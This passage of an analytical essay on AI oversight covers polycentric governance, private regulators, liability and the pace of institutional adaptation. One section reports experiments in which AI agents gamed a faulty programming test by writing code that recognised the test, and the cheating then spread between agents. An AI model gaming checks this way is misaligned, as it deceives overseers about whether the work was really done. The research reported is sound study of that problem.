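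The treatment of retired people doesn't show how a government would treat its citizens if hardly anyone worked. Today's workers include retired people's children and expect to retire themselves, so a government that abandoned retired people would anger workers it still needs. Even so, a government has to act to remove an established right, but it can withhold a new one by doing nothing. Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state gives too little weight to this difference.

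Mohseni's model suggests that people should strengthen such rights through lasting commitments while they still have leverage, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Elections depend on people especially directly, since they need officials to count the votes, judges to uphold the result, and soldiers who will not help a defeated government stay in office. Automating the army and the police could therefore endanger elections sooner than automating offices and factories would, even if labour's share of income had barely changed.

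## The view that many overlapping authorities can do what one cannot

Most of the arguments so far concern a single overseer. Advocates of polycentric governance prefer many overlapping authorities of different sizes. Each would deal with the problems it understands best and could catch mistakes that others missed. Solid evidence from cities and villages supports this view. In automated markets, its success would depend on the authorities differing from one another, but many of them may soon rely on the same few AI models.

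### Knowledge that no centre can collect

Part of the case comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. He thought such knowledge could not reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. He therefore concluded that the decision should stay with the "man on the spot".

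That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices pass on the essentials. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce. In Beer's terms, the price attenuates everything that happened at the mine to one number.

Hayek's argument is stronger against planners than against regulators, who set limits and don't need to know where every steamer is. Prices also leave out harms that nobody pays for. The price of tin doesn't rise when a mine poisons a river, unless an authority makes the owner pay. Some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is now recorded digitally, so the operator of a freight platform may know more about half-empty ships than any single shipper does. That weakens the claim that no centre can collect such knowledge, but the centre is usually a company, and public authorities may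 know no more than before.

### Cities without a single government

In the mid-twentieth century, many American reformers wanted to merge the patchwork of cities, counties and special districts around each large city into one government, an ideal also called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) defended the patchwork in an article that Vincent Ostrom later reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). They called it a polycentric political system, one with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other.

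The main argument is that public problems come in different sizes. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but could not control it alone, because the polluted air covered much of southern California. Counties took on the task, and the state then assumed more and more of it. A playground matters mainly to its neighbourhood, and the voters of a city of three million are poorly placed to plan it. A government large enough to deal with smog might take two or three years to improve a sidewalk, so no single boundary suits both kinds of problem.

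A small authority can buy services instead of producing them all itself. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, new cities near Los Angeles bought policing from the county in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. A city could also produce services itself or hire a neighbouring city or a private contractor for some of them. Residents still controlled which services they received, while producers operated at whatever scale was efficient.

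The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested the argument on American police forces in the 1970s. She and her colleagues found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Policing was more efficient in metropolitan areas where many departments ran patrols, and also in those with only a few crime laboratories and radio services. The evidence therefore supports a mixture of large and small providers rather than making every service small.

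### Farmers who still need one another

Elinor Ostrom also studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for others. She documented many communities that had avoided ruining these resources for long periods, although many economists expected users to fail unless a government or a private owner took charge. She shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for her work. The rules varied too much from place to place for any particular rule to separate the successes from the failures, but the lasting systems tended to share eight broader features, which she called design principles.

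| Design principle | Example on a village canal |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which farms may take water, and from where |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Farms that take more water contribute more labour |
| Users can help change the rules | Farmers revise the rota at an annual meeting |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Farmers appoint the guard who checks the gates |
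| Penalties start low and rise | A first offence brings a small fine |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A village committee hears complaints within days |
| The government recognises users' right to make rules | Officials do not overrule the rota |
| Nested layers in larger systems | Each branch canal has a committee, and so does the main canal |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed these principles. In two-thirds, robust systems followed most of the principles and failed systems did not.

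Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared 183 farmer-run irrigation systems in Nepal with 48 run by a government agency. Ostrom reports in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that 53% of the farmer-run systems reliably delivered enough water to the far end of the canal, compared with 11% of the agency-run systems. The agency's systems generally had more modern equipment, but the farmers' systems were also in better repair and supported more crops, even after the researchers allowed for size and slope.

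Ostrom's explanation resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account of implicit influence. A traditional dam of mud and wood needs frequent rebuilding. The farmers nearest the source cannot do this work without the farmers at the far end, so they have to share the water. Where a permanent dam made that labour unnecessary, the farmers nearest the source tended to soak their own fields first. "Without being needed, their interests can be ignored," Ostrom writes of the farmers at the far end. Lining a canal, by contrast, helped those farmers because more water reached them.

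The comparison was not an experiment, and farmers may have kept control mainly where they already cooperated well. Some farmer-run systems failed completely. The design principles also suit a canal better than a market full of AI systems. Farmers on one canal know one another, can see who is taking water, and meet every year. People denied credit on the basis of the same model may live in different countries and never learn that they have this in common.

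### How variety adds up

The theory of polycentric governance comes partly from Ashby. Vincent Ostrom had long conversations with him at Stanford in 1955–56, and *Ostroms on self-governance* traces how Ashby's law of requisite variety shaped the Ostroms' later work. They adopted the law's popular, overstated version, in which governing institutions must be at least as complex as what they govern. Their solution, which is to share the work among many bodies so that no single body has to match the complexity of the whole, does not depend on that version.

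Suppose each of ten towns can face any of 20 problems, each with a different remedy. Together, the towns can be in 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) different situations, which is 43 bits of variety. A central office that sent out one combined order for all ten towns would need about ten trillion possible orders. Ten local bodies could match this with 20 responses each, because each body's choice has 4.3 bits of variety and ten independent choices add up to 43.

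Ten bodies that always react alike have only 4.3 bits of variety between them, the same as one body. Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose the same software gives all ten bodies the same recommendation, and each body follows it nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other 19 responses for itself. Together they then have about 13 bits, so they have lost more than two-thirds of their variety even though every official remains free to disagree.

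The 43 bits are a maximum, and they help only if each body's choices depend on what is wrong in its own town. The problems also have to be separable, since a town that reduces its smog by moving its factories to the border makes its neighbour's work harder. The multi-scale version of Ashby's law implies that a polycentric system also needs some larger authorities, for actions such as closing a national market. McNealy (2024), in *Adding Complexity to Advance AI Organizational Governance Models*, recommends mixing several forms of governance for AI because a single agency often provides too little oversight.

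### Private regulators with public targets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes a way to add overseers without building new public agencies. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators in each field. Each AI company would buy regulation from one of them. That regulator would develop testing tools and complaint procedures and directly regulate the company, while the government checked that the regulator achieved the required results. The regulators could compete on cost or convenience, but not on how well they achieve the government's goals.

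In Ashby's terms, the government sets a loose goal and needs only a few responses, chiefly granting, suspending and withdrawing licences. The private regulators supply the rest of the variety. The pair's later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that private regulators could tailor their services to countries with different targets without global coordination. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not work in all circumstances.

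Private regulation works best for harms that are frequent enough to measure. Suppose a government tolerates one major accident per 1,000 company-years, and a private regulator oversees 20 companies for five years, or 100 company-years. If those companies have accidents at exactly the tolerated rate, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in that time. If their accident rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 37%. For rare disasters, the government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their tests and near misses, which takes much of the expertise the government hoped to get from them.

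American lawmakers have begun with a narrower version, in which independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether AI systems meet safety standards. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 and Connecticut's legislature has authorised a pilot, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for the idea. California's bill became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described the organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum.

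Illinois requires independent audits of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. As of July, no other AI law in the United States did so, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A draft federal bill would have large developers hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the federal government licenses and oversees.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that this approach "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". It could well shorten the response lag, since experts can change a test faster than a legislature can change a statute. But a better test helps only if someone acts on a bad result, and an organisation that relies on developers for income has a reason to avoid reporting one.

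### Insurers and citizens' agents

Liability law can also turn private companies into overseers, so that insurers, rather than officials, have to understand the machines. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 million of damage, and the law makes its operator pay. An insurer would charge at least €500,000 a year to cover the risk. If a safer design cut the chance to 0.2%, the premium could fall to €100,000, so the operator would gain by paying up to €400,000 a year for that design.

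This incentive fails for the largest harms. A company worth €1 billion has no more to lose from a €100 billion disaster than from a €1 billion one, and compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount insurers can pay. Insurers also need their customers' accidents to be mostly unrelated. With 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of an accident in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all of them use the same faulty model, there may be no claims for years and then 1,000 at once. Victims also have to prove which system caused the harm, and Janssen's example of the two bank agents suggests that they may not be able to do this from ordinary logs.

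AI agents might also let citizens protect themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many harms by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose noise from a data centre costs each of 10,000 neighbours €30 a year, and quieter equipment would cost the operator €200,000 a year. The neighbours would together gain €300,000 a year from the quieter equipment, but few people would negotiate over €30. Agents that could negotiate for a few cents might reach a deal. They could also compare the prices or loan terms their owners receive and report a pattern that no single customer would notice.

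Easier bargaining would leave some old problems unsolved. Each neighbour's agent has a reason to exaggerate the harm or let others pay. If the operator has a legal right to make noise, the neighbours must pay for quiet, and poor neighbourhoods can afford less of it. A government would still have to decide who holds which rights and enforce the agreements. The agents would also have to be loyal to their owners, but the companies that supply them may want to please other customers too.

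### Gaps, lenient regulators and capture

In August 2019 a lightning strike in Britain triggered a response on the electricity network that worked as intended but cut off more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. Most other services recovered quickly, but the power cut tripped control systems on 60 commuter trains. Half of them could not restart until a technician arrived, and major London stations closed for several hours. Judge and Elahi use the case in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* to illustrate how risks spread between connected systems. Electricity and railway regulators could each be satisfied with their own sector and still miss a danger of this kind.

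Judge and Elahi suggest that independent bodies could do much of the work under an authority that sets the overall direction. That authority could look for gaps, but it would have to see across the whole system to find them, which brings back part of the original problem.

Competition between authorities creates a different danger, because a company that chooses a lenient regulator can leave other people to live with the results, whereas a resident who moves to a town with low taxes and few police officers has to live with both. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors recognised this limit and recommended competition only for services whose effects stay within an authority's boundaries. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the results private regulators must achieve, so that regulators cannot attract customers by lowering standards. This works only as well as the government can measure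 those results.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Overlap can make this easier or harder, depending on how many approvals a company needs. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of capturing each of ten regulators, independently of the others. It has a 65% chance of capturing at least one, which is enough if a single approval lets it sell everywhere, but almost no chance of capturing all ten. However, requiring all ten approvals would also block 65% of safe products if each regulator independently rejected 10% of them by mistake. A better arrangement gives different bodies different powers. For example, one can license a system, another can investigate it, and a court can declare its results unlawful, as Australia's Federal Court did in a case about Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

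Some harms are too widespread for any local body to contain. Towns near Los Angeles had little reason to pay for clean air that their neighbours would share, especially if it left their factories with higher costs than competitors next door. Southern California's water suppliers had a similar conflict over shared groundwater, which state courts could settle because they had authority over all the parties. But when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in a hundred, no court or legislature has authority over all its users.

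### When the overseers are copies of one another

Suppose each of ten overseers has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on the same AI model and so miss the same faults, the chance is 30%. This could happen even if each authority has its own budget, staff and legal powers. The danger is realistic because three companies already supply most of the language models that businesses build into their software.

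In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the test had therefore cheated, for example by writing a program that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer the test required.

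Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a cheat accepted by the automatic check then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the agents who then saw them, 34% also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

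Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no central check marked work as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

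Warnings worked much better before an authority had approved the cheat. In small teams, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that the check had accepted it. Decentralised correction can therefore work among machines, at least on tasks like these, if honest agents speak up early. A hasty official approval can undo much of the warnings' effect, because every agent that sees it learns what will pass.

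In Elinor Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they could not communicate, but groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. The agents in Vaid's experiments could warn their neighbours but not fine them, so the results do not show whether stronger powers would have stopped the cheating.

All 12 networks also consisted of copies of one OpenAI model, so they had far less variety than one might expect from 256 separate overseers. In a smaller experiment, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result does not show that it is safe to use one company's models for every overseer. A network that mixed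 models from several companies would test polycentric governance more directly, since it could show whether different overseers catch what copies of one overseer miss.

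## The view that institutions will have time to adapt

Overseers need time to learn what a new technology does and to change their rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have decades for this, because people and organisations change their habits much more slowly than laboratories improve their models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and see it as a tool that people can keep under control. Much of the evidence on adoption supports them. But slow adoption helps an oversight body only if that body changes at least as fast as the firms it oversees, and there is little sign of that yet.

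### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the development of a technology from its spread and divide each into two stages. The table is based on Narayanan's conference slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
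| Innovation | A code editor that uses the model | Studies of how much it helps users | A capable model may be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Someone builds a simple app with it | Surveys | People have to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

The last stage of factory electrification took the longest. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came decades after electric power went on sale, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

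A software company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them might use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures all predate today's tools.

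Harm arises when somebody uses a model, so hospitals, employers, courts and regulators all get a chance to intervene. Many limits on AI also lie outside the software. A model that improves its own design is still subject to a rule that a doctor must sign each prescription.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can predict AI's social effects well enough to prevent all the harmful ones. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who published predictions for 2026 in 2021. He was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has since acknowledged. They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, for example, software companies learned to issue patches quickly, and later to pay outsiders who reported flaws, without governments rationing computers.

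*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same pair, concedes two points that weaken the case. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI, so slow adoption gives no protection against deliberate misuse. Resilience also depends on polycentric governance, in which legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools all do their part, and the essay says the US government is bad at organising this.

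### What they now concede about fast progress

In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, restated the position and announced a new research organisation. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They accept that progress has been rapid on tasks where success is easy to check, and say they take recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research) seriously. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and that it mattered little to their argument.

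Kapoor and colleagues have not conceded that self-improvement is near. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended research and tasks with checkable answers. When they had AI agents attempt such research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a similar result when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

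The concession about speed barely weakens the theory, since its 2025 version already predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced quickly. The change of tone about institutions is more significant. The original essay held that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions, while the 2026 statement says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

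### Resistance, conflict and reversal

Institutions may also change because people force them to. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences uses this point to criticize gradual disempowerment, the view that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. Society in their scenarios slides towards disaster with little resistance, which he says has seldom happened in earlier periods of disruptive technological change.

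Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could alter the path, including interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, even if it is false, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by acting on a rumour. If a company lays off 1,000 people after a bad investment and the public blames AI, the political effect is the same as if AI had taken the jobs.

Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios may use AI. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. But people whose incomes depend on AI also have reason to organise in its defence.

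Early choices can become hard to undo, which Jedlička calls path dependence and lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width and fixed the choice for later generations. Decisions about whether to publish an AI model's weights, or what to train it on, may be similarly hard to reverse. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide loss of influence is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate.

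The remaining mechanisms are psychological and have opposite effects. People become attached to machines that respond to them. In one experiment Jedlička describes, within days children formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI before it exists. If enough people believe the prediction and act on it, they may prevent it from coming true.

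These mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely without making a good outcome more likely. Lock-in and attachment could deepen people's dependence on AI, and a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper does not establish when each mechanism would prevail. The paper also somewhat understates the argument it criticises, since Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts and protest among the ways people influence institutions.

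Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures people would resist also weaken resistance, since strikes and protests have less force against institutions that no longer need people. Jedlička reports that they expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution. The screenwriters' success fits their argument, because the studios had no other way to get good scripts. The Luddites' failure fits it too. The British government sent some 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but it still needed those troops to obey. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while institutions still need people's work and obedience.

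### Voters and neighbours

Americans have become more concerned about AI. Half of US adults are more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% are more excited than concerned, according to Pew surveys cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both main parties (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

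The November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, tested whether such opinions would affect politics. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

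Local opposition has had more direct effects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, estimated that residents and local officials blocked $18 billion of US data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre after protests about the water it would use in the Arizona desert. The developer switched to a design that needs much less water and pursued the project outside the city's jurisdiction.

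Tucson's residents changed how a company would build a data centre but gained no say over what its computers would do. Even if a town keeps out every data centre, its schools, banks and employers will still use AI hosted elsewhere. The elections could matter more, because Congress can regulate how AI is used. So far they show that the resistance Jedlička expected exists and that politicians have noticed it, but not that it can redirect the technology.

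### How American railways regained control

The sociologist James Beniger's *The Control Revolution* (1986) describes how an earlier economy outpaced the people managing it. Before steam power, goods moved no faster than wind, water or animals could carry them, and a merchant could supervise a business through letters and personal contacts. Railways moved goods and people faster than managers could keep track of them. On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts met head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger.

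The company reorganised within months. It introduced fixed timetables, written rules and a clear chain of command, so that someone was always responsible for knowing where each train should be. In the 1850s the Erie Railroad added the telegraph, which let a central office learn about a delay in time to hold other trains. In the control loop, the telegraph sped up sensing, the timetable set the standard for comparison, and the new bureaucracy decided and intervened.

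Solving the problem in one part of the economy created it in another. Faster railways delivered more goods than wholesalers could handle, and faster distribution encouraged factories to produce more. By the 1880s, one machine could roll about forty times as many cigarettes a day as a skilled worker. This was more than existing customers would buy, so manufacturers turned to national advertising to manage demand as well. Beniger dates the start of this "crisis of control" to the 1840s and traces the methods used to address it into the 1930s.

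Individual companies could therefore adapt in months, but the economy took decades, and public oversight came late. Farmers who depended on a single railway complained for years that it overcharged them. Several Midwestern states began to regulate rates in the 1870s, and Congress created the first federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, 46 years after the collision in Massachusetts.

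Railway workers waited even longer for protection. Accidents killed about 2,000 of them and injured about 20,000 in the year to June 1889 alone. Many lost fingers, hands or their lives because they had to stand between moving cars to join them. An inventor patented a practical automatic coupler in 1873, but Congress did not require such couplers until 1893. The law gave companies until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission extended the deadline to August 1900.

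Beniger's history supports the claim that institutions can catch up with a much faster economy. But managers regained control first, because they needed it to run their businesses. Workers and farmers had to organise and win votes before the government acted for them, and workers had the advantage that the railways could not run without their labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will keep that advantage.

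### Eleven doublings and one law

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing such interventions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily reverse. That advice is compatible with resilience, but it is also a reason not to wait for evidence, since the period when change is easy may end before the evidence arrives.

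The European Union tried to act early. Its AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| The EU publishes the final law | July 2024 | 39 |
| Original start of most high-risk rules | August 2026 | 64 |
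| New start for standalone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 80 |
| New start for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 88 |

Legislators adapted the law while they were still writing it. The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT came out, and the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 postponement left some duties unchanged. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the original law demands too much, still calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

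METR tracks AI capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk rules are due to apply 40 months later. At that rate, the horizon would double about 11 times in those 40 months, growing by a factor of about 2,000. During the 16-month postponement of the rules alone, it would double more than four times, growing by a factor of about 20.

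The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate has varied. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one about every four months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be close to 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, when the high-risk rules take effect.

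Progress could also speed up. METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government trying to judge how much time it has to adapt would therefore have to rely largely on METR's word.

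### Why a doubling of capability does not double social change

A longer time horizon adds only the tasks between the old length and the new one. When it rises from 27 hours to 54, a company gains nothing on work that takes ten minutes, and it may have few self-contained tasks that take a week. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the errors, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. METR's tasks also mostly have checkable answers, unlike much of the work of a manager or judge.

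Bottlenecks outside the software matter even more. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave a seven-year wait. Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine as an example, but go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. If they could, much of the delay would be a political choice.

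Estimates of AI adoption depend on what the survey counts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that 39.4% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly twice the share who had a personal computer three years after its introduction. By late 2025, 21% of US workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The share of employees who use AI at work at all was 40%, double the share in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).

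Use is much lower when measured in hours. Narayanan puts generative AI's share of US working time at between 0.5% and 3.5%, and the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The estimate therefore assumes that AI raises productivity by 25% in each hour of use. At that rate, a tenfold increase from the lower figure, to 5% of working time, would raise overall productivity by only 1.25%. The European Central Bank's survey of businesses shows the same gap between trying a tool and relying on it.

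None of this guarantees that adoption will stay slow. Electricity also had little measurable effect on productivity for decades before it transformed industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that more capable systems could remove the usual obstacles themselves, by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. A software agent that can read a company's files and rewrite its procedures might reorganise work in weeks, whereas factory owners took a generation to reorganise around electricity. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a gradual start is no guide to what comes later.

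Averages can also hide the places where speed matters most. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The failure of a power grid that relies on AI could cause a national emergency, even though the grid would account for a tiny share of national working hours. Harmful uses may also spread faster than helpful ones, because it is easier to destroy than to build, as Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*.

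Oversight bodies also face the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, including old equipment, rigid procedures and rules that only a legislature can change. They have no competitors to push them to overcome these, whereas a trading firm that falls behind loses money within days. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of how slowly institutions change, since it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In the United States, the agency that runs air traffic control is also the aviation safety regulator.

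## Financial regulators and the markets they fell behind

Financial regulators have more staff, data and legal power than most oversight bodies, yet they have fallen behind markets at least twice in recent decades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American authorities decided not to supervise a fast-growing market in private contracts, even though one of their agencies had asked whether it should be supervised. In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for any official to intervene. Better technology might have helped in 2010, but it would have made little difference to the decision not to supervise private contracts.

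### Derivatives before 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency, an interest rate or a bond. Some derivatives trade on exchanges. The rest are private deals between two parties, known as "over-the-counter" derivatives. In the 1990s, US banks did not have to report these deals to any central registry.

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, asked the public whether the market for over-the-counter derivatives, which are traded privately, needed new rules on matters such as record-keeping, capital and fraud. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), as the request was titled, contained no draft rules, and the CFTC stated that the request did not change the legal status of any contract. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected at once.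 They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared that the question alone would unsettle the market. Under the law at the time, a futures contract was generally invalid unless it traded on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that a private contract was a future, the party losing money on it might refuse to pay.

Bills to restrain the CFTC soon followed. Its chair, Brooksley Born, warned a House committee in July that one of them would stop the agency from acting even in a market emergency (Born, *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, 1998). In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion of derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded fourteen banks and brokers to put in $3.6 billion. The CFTC (1998) had extended its deadline for comments to 13 October. That month, Congress barred it from making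 rules on the subject for six months.

By June 2000 the CFTC had a new chair and was itself proposing to exempt most of these contracts, in *Exemption for Bilateral Transactions* (2000). That December, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most over-the-counter derivatives between large institutions from the CFTC's authority and left the SEC with little power over them beyond pursuing fraud.

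The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* sets out the arguments for and against regulating these markets. Critics thought regulation was unnecessary in most of them, slowed innovation and helped foreign competitors. Supporters feared for the stability of the financial system. The case against regulation had some force, since a bank's traders can judge a contract at least as well as an official can, but no bank could see how many other banks depended on the same trading partner.

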